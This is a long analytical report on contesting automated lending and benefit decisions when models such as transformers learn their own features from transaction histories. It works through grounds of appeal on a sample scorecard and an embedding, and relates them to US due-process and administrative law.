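# Contesting automated decisions when the model learns its own features

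## Features, reasons and grounds of appeal

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer programs to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Such a program converts facts about a person into a score and compares it with a cut-off. To challenge the result, people who are turned down need something specific to dispute: an error in the facts, a factor that should not have counted, or a misapplied rule. How easily they can find it depends on how the program represents people.

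### Features, weights and thresholds

A feature is a quantity used as an input to the decision, such as an applicant's salary or the number of payments she missed in the last 24 months. Lenders rely on features because they cannot observe whether an applicant will repay. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe this more generally as inferring a hidden property of a person from measured properties that correlate with it.

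A weight determines how much a feature raises or lowers the score. The score is the sum of the weighted features, and the threshold is the score an applicant must reach. Statistics alone cannot determine where to set the threshold. A higher threshold shuts out more people who would have repaid but lets in fewer who will default. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice between those errors as an ethical decision that the lender has to make.

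### Three kinds of system

In the simplest systems, people set both the features and the weights. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, give two examples that involve no machine learning: an agency that turns its existing eligibility policy into software, and an employer that automatically rejects applicants who lack certain minimum qualifications.

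In other systems people choose the features, but a computer learns the weights from past cases. For example, a doctor may enter a few facts about a patient, such as whether she has a uterine scar, into a program that advises on caesarean delivery and has learned how strongly each fact is associated with each outcome. The past cases can be human judgments, such as the grades teachers gave to essays, or outcomes, such as whether people repaid their loans. Barocas and colleagues treat these as separate forms of automation, since a program that learns to grade as teachers did also reproduces their faults. The difference matters less to someone preparing an appeal, because in both cases people wrote the list of features and can explain what each one means.

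US credit law makes a slightly different distinction, based on how a scoring system was developed and validated. eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), the rule against discrimination in lending, recognises a credit scoring system as "empirically derived" only if its developers compared creditworthy with noncreditworthy applicants, validated the result by accepted statistical methods and keep revalidating it. Any other system counts as a "judgmental system". A points card whose weights were chosen by a committee's judgement is therefore judgmental in law, even if the lender applies it mechanically. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, the definition is meant to determine which systems may use age as a predictive factor.

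The remaining kind of system learns its own features instead of using a list that someone wrote. The model receives a raw record, such as every transaction on a bank account, and forms intermediate patterns during training. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an online textbook at artint.info, quotes the researchers LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who explain that an algorithm called backpropagation indicates how to adjust the internal parameters each layer of the network uses to compute its representation from the previous layer's. Engineers call the resulting list of numbers for one person an embedding. These numbers affect the score just as missed payments do on a points card, but nobody has defined what any of them stands for.

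### A scorecard and a namesake

To illustrate what named features make possible, suppose a lender uses a points card on which every applicant starts at 500 and needs 520 for approval. One applicant has a good income and has lived at her address for years, but she uses her credit card heavily and her file shows one missed payment. The missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name.

| Entry | Points as recorded | Points after correction |
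|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 |
| Income | +40 | +40 |
| Years at the address | +20 | +20 |
| High card use | −25 | −25 |
| Missed payments (30 off for each) | −30 | 0 |
| Score | 505 | 535 |
| Decision at a threshold of 520 | Refused | Approved |

Credit bureaus do make this mistake. *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), from the US National Consumer Law Center, describes "mixed files", in which one consumer's report contains information about other people with similar names and Social Security numbers. It also cites a Federal Trade Commission study of all types of credit report errors. The study found verified errors for one in five consumers, and errors serious enough to lead to a refusal or a higher price for one in 20.

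The applicant can compare each entry on this card with what she knows about her own life and identify any that are false. She can dispute a false entry even if the lender keeps the points secret. If the lender discloses them, she can also redo the sum.

### Five grounds of appeal

A ground of appeal is a specific defect that entitles a person to a review or a reversal if she can show it. The scorecard allows five grounds: a wrong fact, an improper criterion, a misapplied rule, a relevant circumstance left out, and different treatment of similar cases.

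The namesake's missed payment is a factual error. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests that an applicant who learns that low income led to her refusal could contest the decision on the ground that the lender's data about her finances were inaccurate or incomplete. But correcting an error does not always reverse the decision. Suppose the applicant had two missed payments of her own besides the namesake's. She would score 445, and the correction would raise her score to 475, but the lender would still refuse her.

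A criterion can be improper even when every entry in the applicant's file is true. If the card also took off 20 points for being unmarried, our applicant, who is unmarried, would drop from 535 to 515 and lose the loan even with her file corrected. Regulation B lists marital status as a prohibited basis, along with race, color, religion, national origin, sex, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Under the CFPB's commentary, an empirically derived system may use only age from this list as a variable, and may not count it against an elderly applicant.

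A criterion can also be improper because it has no bearing on the decision. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. The law gives less help here, because government decisions often need a rational basis but private firms have no corresponding general duty. A person may also know the criterion without being able to show what is wrong with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case concerned the use of personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. Behm had to prove that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his result was connected with his disorder, and that the disorder had little or nothing to do with doing the job.

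A misapplied rule is a gap between the policy and what the program does. If the lender's policy counts only payments missed in the last 24 months, and the program deducts 30 points for one missed three years ago, the score is wrong even though the fact is true and the criterion is proper. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum and colleagues (2020) regard the whole point of contesting as checking afterwards whether the decision maker followed the relevant rules in a particular case. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, explain that software departs from policy when programmers make mistakes in translating it or make their own judgment calls where it is vague. Flawed software can do great harm before anyone establishes the fault. British courts relied on it to convict hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years. An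 appeal on this ground requires a rule that exists apart from the program. When the weights come from data, much of the rule exists only in the program, so there is less to compare the program with.

Suppose instead that the missed payment was the applicant's own, and that her credit card use was high only because she had paid for a work trip that her employer refunded a week later. The lender's scorecard has no entry for refunds. She would reach 530 without the 25-point deduction, but she can raise the refund only by asking someone to look beyond the scorecard. Barocas and colleagues report a real case in which a relevant circumstance was left out. An assessor for a state caregiver program had to record whether a person had any foot problems, and entered none because the person was an amputee. Huang and Grote give a subtler, hypothetical case, in which a model predicts chronic fatigue for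 a man called Yaojun because he is a vegan and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron. He can accept that the model is right 95% of the time and still argue that his case is in the other 5%.

Barocas and colleagues discuss the philosopher Frederick Schauer's view that a decision maker may stop looking for such circumstances when the cost of more information outweighs the benefit. They reply that applicants can often supply the missing fact themselves at almost no cost, so a system that gives them no chance to do so may fail Schauer's own test. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests a procedure modeled on US employment discrimination suits, in which the person first makes out a case and the decision maker can then answer that a different decision would have demanded significant resources or done disproportionate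 harm to others. This seems sensible, since each side has to prove what it is better placed to know.

To show that like cases were treated differently, an appeal has to compare two applicants. A fixed scorecard gives identical applicants identical scores, so with a card like this one any difference in treatment comes from outside the card, as when the lender revises it between two applications or a loan officer waives the threshold for one applicant and not the other. Cases are harder to judge when the applicants are similar but not identical. Someone with income points and high card use scores 515 and is refused, while someone with only the points for her address scores 520 and gets the loan. Their scores are close, but their circumstances differ and the lender has to set the threshold somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two applicants who differ only in that one is 17 and the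 other 18, where the difference in legal capacity justifies opposite decisions.

An applicant normally sees only her own file, which is a practical obstacle because comparing files can provide strong evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from the company iTutorGroup in 2023, after results across applicants showed that its hiring software was filtering out older people.

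### Contestability, recourse and justification

A ground of appeal is useful only to someone who can find and support it. Huang and Grote therefore define a decision as contestable if the affected person receives information on which she can base a demand to revoke it. They use "revoke" loosely, to include a review, a correction or a fresh run of the procedure. The person need not be an expert, although experts may help her.

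Recourse, by contrast, is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. For the refused applicant, good recourse would be to reduce her card use, which would take her from 505 to 530. The advice is correct, but it leaves another woman's missed payment on her file, and she has to work around the error. As Huang and Grote put it, recourse is forward-looking and assumes cooperation, with the applicant accepting the present decision as sound. Contesting is adversarial and concerns a decision already made, and the lender may prefer that she not find the mistake, because it could lose trust or face liability. A single explanation will rarely serve both purposes, because recourse requires features that a person can change, while the improper criteria she might contest tend to be ones she cannot, such as race or age.

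Huang and Grote also distinguish contestability from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the system at all. Justification depends on the system's record across everyone it scores. Experts test the system, and the developer and the lender bear the burden of proof. An applicant who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case, such as a stranger's debt counted as hers, and a scorecard can make such an error even if it predicts default very well.

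In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework and found no consensus on what contestability is. Some submitters took a broader view and wanted people to be able to contest an algorithm's design, including its features, training data and decision rules. Huang and Grote keep the narrow sense because defending a system to the public and disputing one decision can require quite different information. This report separates the two for the same reason.

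Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the strength of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. The lender should investigate if the applicant points out that the missed payment is on an account she never opened, and approve her once she proves that the account is her namesake's and the sum comes to 535. Huang and Grote's definition requires only the triggering standard. This is fair to people who cannot see inside the system, but it also means that a decision can count as contestable when the person does not yet have any prospect of winning.

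An explanation may not enable a person to check whether a decision was correct. Stewart distinguishes why a decision was made from whether it was correct, and describes a loan applicant who is told that she has "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio" but cannot check either assessment. Among the resolved cases in Stewart's collection of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, claimants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and claimants without it succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly accounts for the gap, so the figures do not show that access to evidence makes claimants more likely to succeed.

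A good ground also doesn't guarantee a correction. ProPublica reports that since January 2025 more than 2.7 million credit reporting complaints to the CFPB have gone without relief. Some were presumably unfounded, but one complainant, a Texan, had a very definite ground, reporting that a fraudulent account was still on the file after repeated disputes.

### Wrong about the person, or wrong given the data

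Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a refusal can be mistaken. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true features $x$ make repayment likely enough to warrant approval, meaning that $p(x) > \tau$, where $p(x)$ is the true probability of repayment among people with those features and $\tau$ is the lender's own threshold. The lender doesn't know $x$ or $p$ for certain, so it approves when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is its model and $\tilde{x}$ is the applicant's file. Errors in the model, the file or both can therefore lead to mistaken decisions.

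The namesake's payment is a mistake in the file. The corrected score of 535 proves the refusal wrong given the data only if the scorecard is sound. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender can hardly deny that the scorecard is sound without casting doubt on the model it relies on.

One kind of mistake can occur without the other. If someone whose true record adds up to 505 pays every instalment, the refusal was right given the data but wrong about her. Someone at 535 may lose her job and default. Nobody can observe repayment on the day of the decision, so an applicant can't prove that the lender is wrong about her. The best she can do is offer evidence that it never considered, such as the refund from her employer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the decision maker predicts as well as its information allows, adding features never increases the expected number of decisions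 that are wrong about the person. In practice, though, the lender usually has no model that includes the extra fact, so the applicant has to argue for how much it changes her prospects, and the two sides end up negotiating.

A wrong fact or a misapplied rule shows that a decision is wrong given the data. Someone who points to an omitted circumstance is trying to show that the decision is wrong about the person. Different treatment of like cases shows that two decisions are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong, since the lender may have approved the other applicant in error. The use of an improper criterion does not fit the scheme, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately measure decisions against the decision maker's own principles. A lender that deducts 20 points for being unmarried might even predict repayment more accurately by doing so, but Regulation B would still forbid the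 deduction.

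## What changes when a model learns its own features

Banks that score customers on their spending usually summarise it first. Analysts choose quantities that might predict default, such as average spend over a given period, and a program calculates them for each customer. Three companies have described models that learn from individual transactions instead: the digital bank Nubank in July 2025, the payment network Visa in November 2025 and the banking app Revolut in April 2026. Nubank already uses its model for credit decisions about more than 100 million people.

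### From a transaction history to an embedding

Nubank's model, nuFormer, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) explains how it processes a customer's history. A program first converts each transaction into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. One token marks whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 ranges, and three more give the month, day and weekday. The description, such as a shop's name, becomes a few word fragments. A transaction takes up 14 tokens on average and the model accepts at most 2,048, so roughly 150 transactions fit.

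The network looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token and then updates these vectors in 24 successive layers. The main operation in each layer is attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. In simplified form, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each token's vector, and adds to the vector of token $i$ the weighted average

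$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. In this way the vector for a refund could pick up information about a hotel bill from the week before, and later layers could combine that with the rest of the month's spending. Only the last token can draw on the whole history, so Nubank uses its final vector as the customer's embedding. In the larger version of nuFormer, that is a list of 1,024 numbers.

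Training determines what these numbers measure. Nubank first trained the network to predict the next token in customers' histories, and then to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. No engineer specified what any individual number should measure.

### From an embedding to a score

In the simplest design, the last step is a weighted sum, just as on a points card. If $h$ is the embedding, $w$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a constant, the score is

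$$s = w \cdot h + b = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b.$$

Revolut tried this design with its own model, PRAGMA (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a transformer on the records of 26 million users in 111 countries by hiding parts of each record and having the network reconstruct them. The records covered 24 billion events, including card payments, transfers, trading, messages from the company and screens opened in the app. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a linear model to its embeddings, which typically took a couple of minutes per task. Adjusting a small fraction of the network's parameters for each task worked better still.

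Researchers usually measure such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In nuFormer's main test, the task was to predict whether a customer would default if given a higher credit limit. Braithwaite and colleagues report that nuFormer improved AUC by 1.25% over Nubank's previous model, which used only hand-made features. If the previous AUC had been 0.80, the new one would be 0.81, so the model would rank one more pair in every hundred correctly. Nubank says this is three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. The bank now uses nuFormer for all its customers in one market.

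Nubank still uses named features. The older model used 291 of them, some calculated from transactions and others from sources such as credit bureau scores. In nuFormer, a second network processes such features, and a final network combines the result with the embedding. The bank found that dropping 90% of the hand-made transaction features that nuFormer had made redundant did not reduce accuracy. In a smaller experiment, though, a model with only the named features scored 0.96% below the combined model, and one with only the transformer scored 2.83% below it. The learned features add to the named ones, but on this evidence they are a poor substitute for them.

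Revolut's results support the same conclusion. Ostroukhov and colleagues report that the largest version of PRAGMA, adjusted for credit scoring, had a 12.4% higher AUC than the company's existing model in offline tests. They also gave the model named attributes such as the customer's plan, region and balance band, which raised the smallest version's AUC by 4.9% compared with using events alone.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa transformer trained on about six billion card transactions to detect abnormal behaviour and to supply embeddings for recommending merchants. It beat Visa's deployed detection system by 111% on an in-house measure, and its embeddings improved recommendations by 104%. The model was not built for lending, and Visa was still working towards full production. Visa withholds the names of the 21 attributes that describe each transaction, so an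 outsider who wants to dispute a blocked payment cannot list even the model's raw inputs.

### The refused applicant's embedding

Suppose the lender in the earlier example replaces its points card with a model of this type. The lender feeds in the applicant's bank transactions and her raw credit file, which still contains her namesake's missed payment. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but four are enough to show the calculation. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.

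| Coordinate | Weight | Value as recorded | Contribution | Value after correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.80 | 0.4 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| Constant | | | 0.30 | | 0.30 |
| Score | | | −0.60 | | 0.32 |
| Decision | | | Refused | | Approved |

If the lender published every number here, the applicant could check the addition as easily as before and see that coordinate 2 lowered her score by 0.80, more than anything else did. But she could not tell whether that coordinate's value of 1.0 is right, because nobody has defined what the coordinate measures. Removing the missed payment changes all four coordinates, and the change in the fourth lowers her score even though the correction raises it overall. On the points card, the same correction changed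 only one line, by 30 points.

The weights do not settle what a coordinate means either. Replace the first two coordinates with their sum and their difference, and change the weights from 1.2 and −0.8 to 0.2 and 1.0. The pair still contributes −0.20 before the correction and 0.52 after it. More generally, for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$w \cdot h = \left((R^{-1})^{\mathsf T} w\right) \cdot (R h),$$

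so the lender could exchange the whole set of coordinates for another without changing anyone's score. Someone could perform the same algebra on a points card, but the entry for income would keep its meaning because the lender defined income before calculating anything. Researchers can look for meaningful patterns in an embedding afterwards, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites it as features people may be able to label. Those labels would be hypotheses about the model, and the applicant would need some reason to trust them.

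Embeddings can still contain recognisable information. When Yeh and colleagues plotted Visa's merchant embeddings in two dimensions, merchants from the same country formed clusters, and drug stores lay close to grocery stores. But this information was in the merchants' positions relative to one another, and the researchers could see it only because they had a whole collection of embeddings and already knew the merchants' countries and categories. An applicant has only her own embedding, so she can't make the same comparison.

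### What happens to each ground

An applicant can still appeal on the basis of a wrong fact, such as a payment recorded as missed when she made it, but the appeal is harder to prepare. The raw file is much longer than a points card, and nothing in it indicates which entries mattered. She also cannot work out how a correction would change her score, so she has to ask the lender to run the model again. Some corrections will have no effect. In a model like nuFormer, correcting an amount makes no difference if the new amount falls in the same one of the 21 ranges as the old one, and neither does correcting a transaction that did not fit into the 2,048-token input.

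She would also need the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Braithwaite and colleagues explain that a transaction's amount, description and status can change as it moves from pending to approved or reversed. Nubank therefore gives the model each transaction as it existed on the scoring date, and compares current records with old snapshots. The comparison revealed that, because of a fault, early repayments of buy-now-pay-later purchases had altered the dates of earlier transactions. An applicant who downloaded her history a month later could be checking different data from what the model scored.

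She can also no longer identify one type of factual error. If the pattern of her deposits resembles that of people who have lost their jobs, the embedding may in effect encode her as unemployed. If an application form falsely listed her as unemployed, she could refute it with a payslip, but the embedding spreads the mistake over many unnamed numbers, and every transaction behind it is accurate.

Challenges based on an improper criterion are weakened most. If a points card takes off 20 points for being unmarried, the applicant can quote the line. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that a model discriminates by age and can use this as an argument in legal proceedings. That depends on somebody being able to identify age in the model. Even if a lender removes the field for marital status, its model can form a similar pattern from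 joint bills and transfers between spouses, without anyone intending it. The applicant might suspect this, but she could not show it from her own embedding. She would need results for many married and unmarried applicants.

The applicant can still object to a whole category of data. If a lender scored people on which screens they opened in its app, as PRAGMA's inputs would allow, she could argue that this data has no place in a credit decision, whatever pattern the model found in it. Lenders have a related difficulty when they explain a refusal. US rules require the reasons in a refusal notice to "relate only to those factors actually scored", which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets as requiring accuracy about the model. A lender could literally satisfy that wording by giving "Coordinate 2" as the reason, but this would not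 tell the applicant why she was refused.

An applicant can argue that a rule was misapplied only if there is a rule, and the learned part of the model has none apart from the model itself. With the points card, the applicant could object if the program ignored the policy's 24-month limit on missed payments. If the network has learned to give old missed payments some weight, it contradicts no policy. The applicant loses this ground of appeal for the learned part of the decision but keeps it for the written rules around it. Lenders still choose a threshold, set eligibility conditions and specify which records the model may use. An applicant can appeal if the lender used the wrong threshold, or fed in seven years of records when its policy allowed two.

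The omitted circumstance is the one ground on which a learned model may help the applicant. Her transaction history, unlike the points card, includes her employer's refund for the work trip, so the model may already have allowed for it. But if she is still refused, the lender can reply that the refund was in the data, and neither side can easily tell whether it affected the decision.

Circumstances outside the data remain as good a ground for contesting a decision as before. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that evidence about a feature the decision maker neglected can be enough to overturn a decision. A person contesting a decision can produce a letter from a new employer without understanding the embedding. Huang and Grote also do not require useful information to be about the model's internal logic, partly because errors sometimes originate elsewhere.

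A fixed model still gives identical records identical scores, so an applicant can still complain if the lender waives the threshold for someone else. But it is harder for her to compare herself with similar applicants. With the points card, she could see that another person had the same income and one fewer missed payment. Two transaction histories will differ in hundreds of details, and the lender can always say that one of them mattered. Showing that the two histories have similar embeddings does not settle the dispute, because nobody has defined what the embedding's coordinates mean. Nubank also rescores its whole customer base every day, so a customer's score may change between two applications even if she thinks her circumstances have not.

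### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

These losses have more than one cause. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints about machine learning that critics often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of why the relationships in them hold. Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" for cases where intuition gives no guidance in either direction, and avoid "counterintuitive" because it suggests a result opposite to what people expect.

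Four mathematical properties can make a model easier to follow. The output changes at a steady rate with each input, moves in only one direction as an input increases, and does not jump, and the model has few inputs. A person can then simulate at least part of the model in their head. The refused applicant can do this with the points card, where every missed payment subtracts 30 points. The formula $w \cdot h + b$ looks just as simple, and Revolut's researchers describe such a model that way. But it is linear only in the coordinates of $h$, which depend on her transactions through many layers of nonlinear calculation. The same purchase could raise the score in one history and lower it in another.

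Selbst and Barocas noticed that learned features pose a further difficulty, because some have no equivalent in human thought and so cannot be described. They set the matter aside in a footnote. In 2018 most models that decided on credit and similar opportunities used features that experts had made by hand, such as length of employment. But nuFormer shows that this no longer holds for at least one very large lender.

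Their best-known example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors could see that this was wrong as medical advice. Patients with asthma did better in the records because they monitored their breathing, went to hospital sooner and received faster and more intensive care. The researchers caught the problem because the model listed asthma by name as a factor. If a network had learned the same pattern in an embedding, doctors would have had no such entry to question. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who writes that when a model is not interpretable, "it is not even possible to have the conversation" about whether its use is acceptable.

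Naming a learned feature does not guarantee that an applicant can successfully contest its use. Selbst and Barocas give the example of a link between pneumonia and skin cancer, which doctors would be wrong to dismiss as an accident of the data but which even an expert could not explain. Our applicant would be in the same position if someone managed to label coordinate 2 as "buys groceries late in the month". She could check whether it was true of her and argue that it was irrelevant, but if it did predict default, she would have to explain why the lender should ignore it. Selbst and Barocas conclude that inscrutability calls for a description of the rules, while nonintuitiveness calls for an explanation of why the rules are what they are, which often requires documents about how the developers built the model. Labeling learned features can at most provide the description.

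### Rules that no one wrote

*Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2020) examines the problem from the perspective of professionals who use predictive systems, such as doctors and lawyers. In older expert systems, engineers wrote down rules obtained from specialists, and other specialists could inspect those rules. A predictive algorithm instead derives its rules from data. With some types of model, including neural networks, even the designers have to infer the reasoning by comparing inputs with outputs.

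An applicant who appeals normally needs someone at the lender to review her case. With a points card, the reviewer can look up why the card penalises high use and judge whether the reason applies to a work trip. If the model uses an embedding instead, the reviewer may know no more than the applicant does about why it penalised her. A right to human review then helps her much less, unless the reviewer can test the model or consider new evidence.

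Mulligan and colleagues add that such systems vary from case to case and change over time, so a system may not treat the same person the same way twice. But a deployed network changes only when its operator updates it, and a lender can store each version. The inputs do change constantly, and a retrained model can have entirely new coordinates, so someone who spent months establishing what coordinate 2 recorded might have to start again after an update. A hand-made feature, such as missed payments in the last 24 months, keeps its definition when a lender refits the weights.

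Bayamlıoğlu (2018) argues in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions* that challenging an automated decision starts with knowing what information about the world the system relies on. A person can then dispute the choice and construction of the features, or the rule that turns the model's output into a consequence. For example, if an insurer infers from someone's search for deep-fryers that they eat a lot of fried food, that person can dispute whether the search is good enough evidence. A loan applicant can dispute the threshold score needed for a loan and the justification for requiring it. When a system builds its features by compressing many variables, the features may lose their physical meaning. If they do, a person can no longer dispute the features but can still challenge the threshold.

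Bayamlıoğlu also asks whether the training data were representative of the person concerned. An applicant who recently arrived from another country could raise this without knowing any of the model's features, by pointing out that the lender trained it on people with long domestic credit histories. That could be enough to start a review but is unlikely to overturn a refusal, because a model can predict well for people who were rare in its training data, and she cannot show that it failed in her case.

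### The case for learned features

Defenders of these models can reply that people are opaque too. A loan officer may reject an applicant because of an impression the officer cannot put into words, and may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. Selbst and Barocas accept that secrecy about the basis of a decision is an old problem that arises without algorithms. They also quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which people did worse than a formula even after seeing its prediction. The people in these studies overruled the formula because they had extra information about the case, and they were wrong more often than not.

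Kahneman's point weakens the argument for appeals as well as for human decisions. If reviewers tend to make predictions worse when they depart from a formula, letting them consider circumstances it omits may add errors. But the studies concern people who overruled a formula on their own initiative. A reviewer who receives proof that a debt belongs to someone else has much better grounds for overruling it. Human involvement can also make a decision less clear. Huang and Grote observe that when a person has the final say, the applicant must also understand how that person used the model's recommendation.

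The comparison with human intuition is less relevant to lending, because lenders have used scorecards for decades and nuFormer replaced a model with named features. The applicant has therefore lost something she had under the previous automated system, even if she would have fared no better with a loan officer.

A stronger reply is that named features can be bad. Bayamlıoğlu mentions the length of a person's social media screen name as an input to credit scoring, and spelling mistakes as a predictor of being overweight. Both are clearly defined. Hand-made features also discard information, which is Nubank's main reason for replacing them. The entry for high card use on our applicant's scorecard was clear and accurate, but it was misleading because it left out the refund. A clear definition lets a person see that a feature is bad, but she still has to persuade someone to disregard it, and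 she might prefer a model that had judged her correctly to begin with.

A more accurate model should make fewer mistakes, so fewer people should need to appeal. That is a benefit, particularly for people who would never have appealed. But the number of people left with a wrong refusal also depends on how many mistakes the lender later reverses. Suppose the old system wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and the lender reverses 200 of those refusals on appeal, leaving 800. A new model that makes 10% fewer of these mistakes would wrongly refuse 900. If only 50 of them now appeal successfully, 850 people are left with a wrong refusal, more than under the old system. With 150 successful appeals, the number would fall to 750.

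These numbers are invented, and published results do not include the real ones. Braithwaite and colleagues state that Nubank measures the deployed system by the reduction in late payments. That measure counts customers who received credit and fell behind, but not applicants who were turned down and would have repaid, because the bank never observes what they would have done. If the threshold stays at a similar level, a higher AUC probably means fewer such applicants, but it does not show how many remain or how many could win an appeal.

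It is also unclear how much accuracy a lender would lose by using only named quantities. Slope, which lends to small businesses, uses a transformer to predict when each of a borrower's regular payments will next arrive. In *CADENCE*, Wu and Huang (2026) explain that general-purpose embeddings are "opaque to credit policy", so their model outputs probabilities of observable events, such as a customer's payment arriving within a given number of days. Slope's existing credit model can use these probabilities as ordinary features, and a borrower could dispute one by producing the contract behind the payment. In a test on past applications, the new features would have let Slope approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate. However, the test compared them with an older method of detecting regular payments, so it doesn't show whether an embedding would have done better.

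## What due process and administrative law require of reasons

US law limits how a government may take away a benefit or a job. Under the Constitution, it cannot deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat a welfare benefit that someone already receives under fixed eligibility rules as property. Administrative law adds rules about how an agency must justify its decisions in court. Neither governs a private bank, so the refused loan applicant cannot rely on them. But suppose she also receives a monthly rent benefit, and the state agency stops paying it because a model with learned features has scored her as probably ineligible based on her bank transactions.

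### Notice and a chance to answer

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to give a person a hearing before stopping her welfare payments. The city had to send timely notice with detailed reasons, and let her present evidence in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide based only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. The Court thought these rights important because the recipients were complaining of wrong facts and misapplied rules, two grounds for challenge that a points card makes easy to find.

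She could not answer a notice that only reported the effect of coordinate 2 on her score. If a second notice said that her income exceeds the legal limit and listed the deposits the agency counted as income, she could reply that one of them was a refund from her employer. The agency can write that notice only if an official has worked out her income. The official may have checked because of the score, but the score does not establish what her income is.

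*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirements more flexible. The Supreme Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand, partly because the agency gave recipients its reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply in writing. Courts now decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken deprivation together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. In rough arithmetic, a safeguard is worth requiring when

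$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a mistaken deprivation without and with the safeguard, $L$ is the loss to the person and $c$ is the cost per case. Courts do not calculate this, but the formula shows what a learned model changes.

Suppose the agency stops 1,000 benefits a year, 80 of them wrongly. Sending everyone the coordinates and weights behind their scores might help two of the 80 prove the mistake. Giving them the records the model used, and rerunning it on corrected ones, might help 40. On these invented figures, $p_0 - p_1$ is 0.002 for the list of coordinates and 0.04 for the rerun. A court applying *Mathews* could therefore order the rerun even if nobody ever explains the coordinates. The rerun would help people whose records contain errors, but not people whose records are correct and who were scored by a model that had learned an improper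 criterion.

### Reasons that a court can review

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on what it took to be settled court rules about managers' duties. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those rules did not cover the purchases and refused to uphold the order on other grounds. The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A person who wins under *Chenery* may therefore get only a new decision with a better explanation. In the 1947 judgment, the Court added that a court should not have to guess at the theory behind an agency's action.

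If the rent agency records only a score of −0.60 as its ground, it has to defend its decision on that ground. Its lawyers cannot tell the court a year later that unexplained deposits were the real problem, even if an expert has since produced a chart that points to them. This is a problem for explanations computed after the decision. The agency could avoid this problem by recording, when it decides, that it relies on the score because tests showed how often such scores are right. That ground is honest, and a court can examine the tests. But some agencies could not offer even this. *The Automated Administrative State* recounts a case over Arkansas's Medicaid software in which officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and its developers and vendors could not or would not explain it. The state agency and its partners also conceded that they had missed errors that the claimants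 found.

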